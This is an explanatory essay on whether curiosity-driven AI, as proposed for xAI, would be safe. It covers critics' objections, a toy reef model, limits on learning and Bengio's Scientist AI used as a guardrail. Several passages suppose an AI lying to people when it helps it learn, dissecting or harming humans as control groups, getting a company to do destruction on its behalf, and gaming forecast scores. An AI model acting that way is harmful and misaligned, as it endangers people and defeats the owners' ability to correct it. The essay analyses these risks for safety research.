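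The reserve is weak evidence of what curiosity alone would do. People protect chimpanzees partly because they care about them, and curiosity has also led people to experiment on chimpanzees in laboratories.

### Accurate answers and a goal of learning

Musk uses "truth-seeking" in more than one sense, often to mean that an AI should give accurate answers. He told Patel that Grok, xAI's chatbot, should say things that are "correct, not politically correct", and should reason from premises that don't contradict each other. He also argues that people shouldn't make an AI lie, and his example is HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Musk's reading, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know what it was, so it decided to deliver them dead.

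An AI can answer accurately without wanting to learn. A chatbot could answer every question truthfully yet have no preference about what it found out between questions, so it would have no reason to keep people alive as objects of study. Musk's argument about humanity depends on the AI wanting to learn, which would make it resemble a knowledge-seeking agent.

An AI whose goal is to learn won't necessarily give accurate answers. Patel pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries while serving those governments, so being rigorous about physics doesn't make someone safe to empower. He also worried that an AI could design a working engine and lie to people about it. Musk replied that "reality is the best verifier", because a rocket with a design error blows up. But a successful launch only tests what the AI knows about rockets, so the AI could still lie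 to people. A knowledge-seeker would lie whenever lying helped it learn more, as in the earlier example of the false flood warnings.

At the launch Musk also described truth-seeking as reducing the error between what one believes and what is true. An agent that took this literally as its goal would be prediction-seeking, and it could succeed by making the world simpler. Suppose a town has four equally likely futures, each following from a different hypothesis about how towns develop. An agent that watched the town would learn which hypothesis was true, gaining 2 bits, so an information-seeking agent would prefer to watch. A prediction-seeking agent would prefer to destroy the town, because every hypothesis would then predict ruins and the agent could forecast the town's future perfectly without learning which hypothesis was true.

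Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Musk's plan in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). He notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

### Alexander's objections

Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) appeared within days of xAI's launch. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, shared Musk's unease about programming one group's morality into AI and admired the goal of understanding the universe, but he objected to making that goal the whole safety plan. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies".

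He first argues that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. The definition of information gain supports this argument because it contains no term for anyone's welfare. Suppose two hypotheses differ only on whether hardship makes societies more inventive. If everyone lives comfortably, both predict the same thing and the agent learns nothing about the question. If the agent imposes hardship on half the population, and the result is as informative as the test for A and B, its expected gain is 0.531 bits.

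A curious AI could also learn enough about human flourishing and move on. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats, learned what happened, and went back to experiments such as testing how long rats would struggle before drowning. In the theory, too, an agent whose prior has finite entropy has only a limited amount to learn.

Alexander then asks whether leaving society intact is an efficient way to study people. An AI might instead dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles, and then run simulations. A simple calculation shows why a few thousand could be enough. Suppose the agent wants to know what share of people have a feature that only dissection reveals, and it starts by treating every share as equally likely. The tenth dissection gives it about 0.06 bits of information, and the thousandth about 0.0007. By then, this question gives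 the agent little reason to dissect more people or to keep the rest alive.

People might not be the most interesting thing for an AI to study either. Alexander suggests that after a thousand years of studying humans, an AI might prefer to replace them with intelligent lizards. Patel asked Musk why an AI wouldn't be more interested in what it could turn people into. Musk answered that people are more interesting than rocks, and that robots would be copies of one another. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different.

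The main weakness in Musk's argument is that he compares humanity with Mars, whereas an agent that maximizes information compares plans. Even if people are the most informative thing in the solar system, the best way to learn from them may involve interfering with them, or the agent may learn more by using their land and energy to experiment on something else.

Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, and it goes on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons. Several goals would explain this behavior. It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and later empty the solar system so that nothing was left to be wrong about. It might care only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because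 children would complicate matters. Or it might value complexity by a measure that ranks random noise above people.

The 2013 definition avoids two of these outcomes. An information-seeking agent learns nothing from noise, and it gains nothing by emptying the world to make it predictable. But the definition does not avoid the control group or the dissections, because those would provide real information. A good definition also doesn't help if training produces some other goal that led to the same behavior in every test.

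### Learning without valuing discovery

Nate Soares (2023), in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, argues that a highly capable AI need not value discovery. It does have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it understands. Some people expect any such AI to be curious, because it couldn't learn otherwise. Soares argues that they confuse this behavior with the drive that evolution gave humans and with the curiosity that humans enjoy and value for its own sake.

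*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains how an AI could do without curiosity. It describes the standard alternative, which is to calculate how useful a piece of information would be for the AI's other goals.

Suppose an AI wants only titanium and can work one of two mines. The first holds 100 tons, and the second is equally likely to hold 60 or 160. Without more information, the AI chooses the second, which holds 110 tons on average. If it surveys the second mine first, it can choose the better mine in either case and expects 130 tons, so the survey is worth 20 tons. The AI could also find out which of two equally likely species of beetle lives near the entrance, but the answer would be worth nothing to it.

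Both facts provide 1 bit of information, so an information-seeking agent would value them equally. But an AI whose goal is to get titanium surveys the mine and ignores the beetles. It would study people too, as long as the results helped it get titanium.

This method can also cover discoveries whose use isn't obvious in advance. The supplement gives the example of a discolored patch of ground that hides treasure. A curious person might dig there just to see. An AI could learn from past cases that odd patches sometimes hide something valuable, and adopt a policy of checking them when that takes little effort.

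One reader replied to Soares that powerful AIs will probably have curiosity drives anyway, because an AI has to become capable before it can plan its learning this well, and such drives are an effective way to train it. Results with *VIME* and similar methods show that curiosity can help in training. Another reader described a fleet of robots that share their experience. Each robot could commit to one hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the fleet would learn from the results even though no robot was curious.

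The supplement accepts that an AI may end up with its own drive to explore, but argues that the AI might replace this drive with a more efficient calculation. That is plausible if curiosity is a means to other goals, but much less plausible for a pure knowledge-seeker, which has no other goal for the replacement to serve. As Everitt and colleagues proved for their realistic agents, an agent that judges changes to itself by its present goal has no reason to give that goal up.

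Musk wants to build curiosity into AI rather than rely on it to appear by itself. But Soares's distinction makes it hard to check whether he has succeeded. Musk told Patel that future training would test an AI's inventions and its new physics against reality, but an AI could pass all such tests either because it valued discovery or because discoveries brought it reward.

### A reef with eight bits

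Soares writes in a footnote that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way for an AI to satisfy its curiosity. Whether an agent would keep what it studies depends on what it can learn by watching it, what it can learn only by destroying it, and how much time the agent has. An example invented for this report shows the calculation.

A coral reef holds 8 bits of information, and the agent has nothing else to study. It can learn 6 bits by watching, at one bit per step. It can learn 5 bits in a single step by cutting the reef apart, but this destroys the reef. The first 3 steps of watching would reveal 3 of those 5 bits, and the other 2 can be learned only by destroying the reef. The last 3 bits from watching, which might concern how the reef recovers from a storm, can be learned only while the reef is alive.

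| Steps of watching before destruction | Bits from watching | Bits from destruction | Total bits | Bits never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Never destroys the reef | 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

An agent that looks one step ahead destroys the reef immediately, because destroying it yields 5 bits and watching it yields 1. A patient agent watches for six steps, behaving as Musk predicts, and then destroys the reef on the seventh for the last 2 bits, as Alexander predicts.

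The agent must be fairly patient even to wait that long. If it looks only four steps ahead, no plan gives it more than 5 bits, so it has no reason to delay destroying the reef. If it discounts the future, it waits only when each step counts for at least about 86 percent as much as the one before. The order of the information also matters. If the 3 bits that only a living reef can provide came first, the agent could learn all 8 bits by watching for three steps and then destroying the reef.

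The patient agent also had nothing else to study. Suppose that other places offer 1 bit per step for as long as the agent runs, and that each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before. If the agent destroys the reef first and then moves on, the discounted total is 104 bits. If it watches for six steps, destroys the reef and then moves on, the total is about 100.9, so it destroys the reef at once. An interesting universe can therefore make a single reef less safe, because watching takes time that the agent could spend elsewhere. This wouldn't happen if the agent could leave a camera at the reef and work elsewhere. Musk's comparison with a nature reserve assumes that watching takes little of the agent's time, as it would with a camera.

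### When the agent can leave the reef intact

Destroying the reef is worth 2 bits after six steps only because the agent's hypotheses still predict different things inside it. If the agent had already cut apart a similar reef, and all its remaining hypotheses predicted the same structure in this one, destroying this one would teach it nothing, so it would have no reason to do so.

If the agent can predict everything the living reef will do, it learns nothing by watching and has no reason to keep the reef. It would then clear the reef away for any experiment on the same site that offered a hundredth of a bit of information.

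Sampling can make most of the destruction unnecessary. If the agent can drill a narrow core that gives it 1.9 of the last 2 bits of information, and the coral heals, it will drill first because it loses nothing by doing so. Destroying the coral would then yield only 0.1 bits, but an agent with no better option would still do it. Sampling protects the reef completely only if it reveals everything that destruction would, or if the agent always has something more informative to do.

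Simulation helps when the agent already has the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. A machine that knows exactly how coral grows can calculate the shape of the skeleton without cutting into the reef, but if it doesn't know, its simulation will only reproduce its assumptions. To make Alexander's simulated people accurate, an AI would likewise first have to get information from real people, and it might do that by dissecting them.

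An intact reef has lasting value to the agent if it keeps providing new information. Suppose that watching still yields a little information after the first six steps, and that the agent values information at each step 99 percent as much as at the step before. Delaying the destruction by one step then reduces the value of the 2 bits it would yield by 1 percent, or 0.02 bits. The agent therefore keeps the reef as long as each step of watching yields more than that. At a steady 0.1 bits per step, it would never destroy the reef.

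However, an agent with finite entropy can't expect a steady gain forever. If it has 100 bits of uncertainty left, it can expect at most 5,000 steps that each bring 0.02 bits or more. That would protect the reef for up to 5,000 years if each step takes a year, but for less than an hour and a half if each step takes a second.

Change alone doesn't make the reef informative, because the random turns of its fish are noise to an information-seeking agent. The same would be true of human history. A surprising election result would be informative if the agent's hypotheses had made different predictions about it, but not if it had depended on events that were random under every hypothesis. Much of what makes people interesting to one another might therefore have little or no value to such an agent.

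Undiscovered methods give the agent another reason to wait. It might expect that a future instrument could extract 30 more bits from a living reef. With the same discounting, the agent keeps the reef as long as the instrument has more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of arriving at the next step. An agent that is very unsure what it will be able to learn later could therefore preserve a great deal for a long time. This may be the best argument for Musk's position, but it depends on the agent continuing to expect such discoveries.

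### Putting limits on learning

A designer who wants to save the reef could forbid the agent from destroying it. The agent would then watch for six steps and learn only 6 of the 8 bits.

Subtracting a penalty for destruction is less reliable. A penalty of 3 bits stops the patient agent, which would gain only 2 bits from destruction at the end. But the agent that looks one step ahead expects 5 − 3 = 2 bits from destruction and only 1 from watching, so it destroys the reef. The penalty would have to be more than 4 bits to stop both, and the designer would have to choose it without knowing how much information the most informative destructive experiment would yield.

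A strict rule has to deal with uncertain harm. If it allows any experiment with at most a 1 percent chance of killing the reef, the agent can run 100 of them and have a 63 percent chance of killing it, so the designer has to limit the total risk. The rule also has to cover indirect harm, because the agent would gain the same 2 bits by persuading a construction company to dig up the reef while it watched. The agent estimates all these risks using its own hypotheses, which may be wrong.

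As a safeguard, Alexander prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If the owner instead made curiosity its basic goal, the owner could not reverse the decision. This is a strong argument for trying curiosity as an instruction first, though Alexander acknowledges that developers don't yet know how to make an AI follow orders reliably either.

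### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more fundamental change in 2025. Their Scientist AI would try to understand the world without having goals in it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

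This design keeps the hypotheses, posterior and mixture of a knowledge-seeking agent, but drops the step that picks the most informative action. This makes it closer to Solomonoff's passive observer.

If people asked a system like this about the reef, it could report that watching would yield 6 bits, that destroying the reef would add 2, and that the reef would not recover. It would have no preference between these options. People could then decide that the last 2 bits weren't worth a reef, a judgment that a pure knowledge-seeker never makes.

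The system would learn more slowly than an agent if nobody ran the experiments it needed. The safety of the arrangement would also depend on the people and machines that used its answers. If a laboratory always ran the experiment the system rated most informative, the laboratory and the system together would behave like a knowledge-seeking agent and destroy the reef on the seventh step.

Even answers can affect the world. If developers scored the system by whether its forecasts came true, a forecast that a bank would fail could earn a high score by causing withdrawals that made the bank fail. The developers would have to make sure training didn't reward the system for such effects.

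Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AIs. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. A curious agent could then choose its own experiments, while a separate system with no interest in the results judged the danger. The people running the guardrail would still have to define serious harm, and it would protect the reef only if their definition included damage to the reef.
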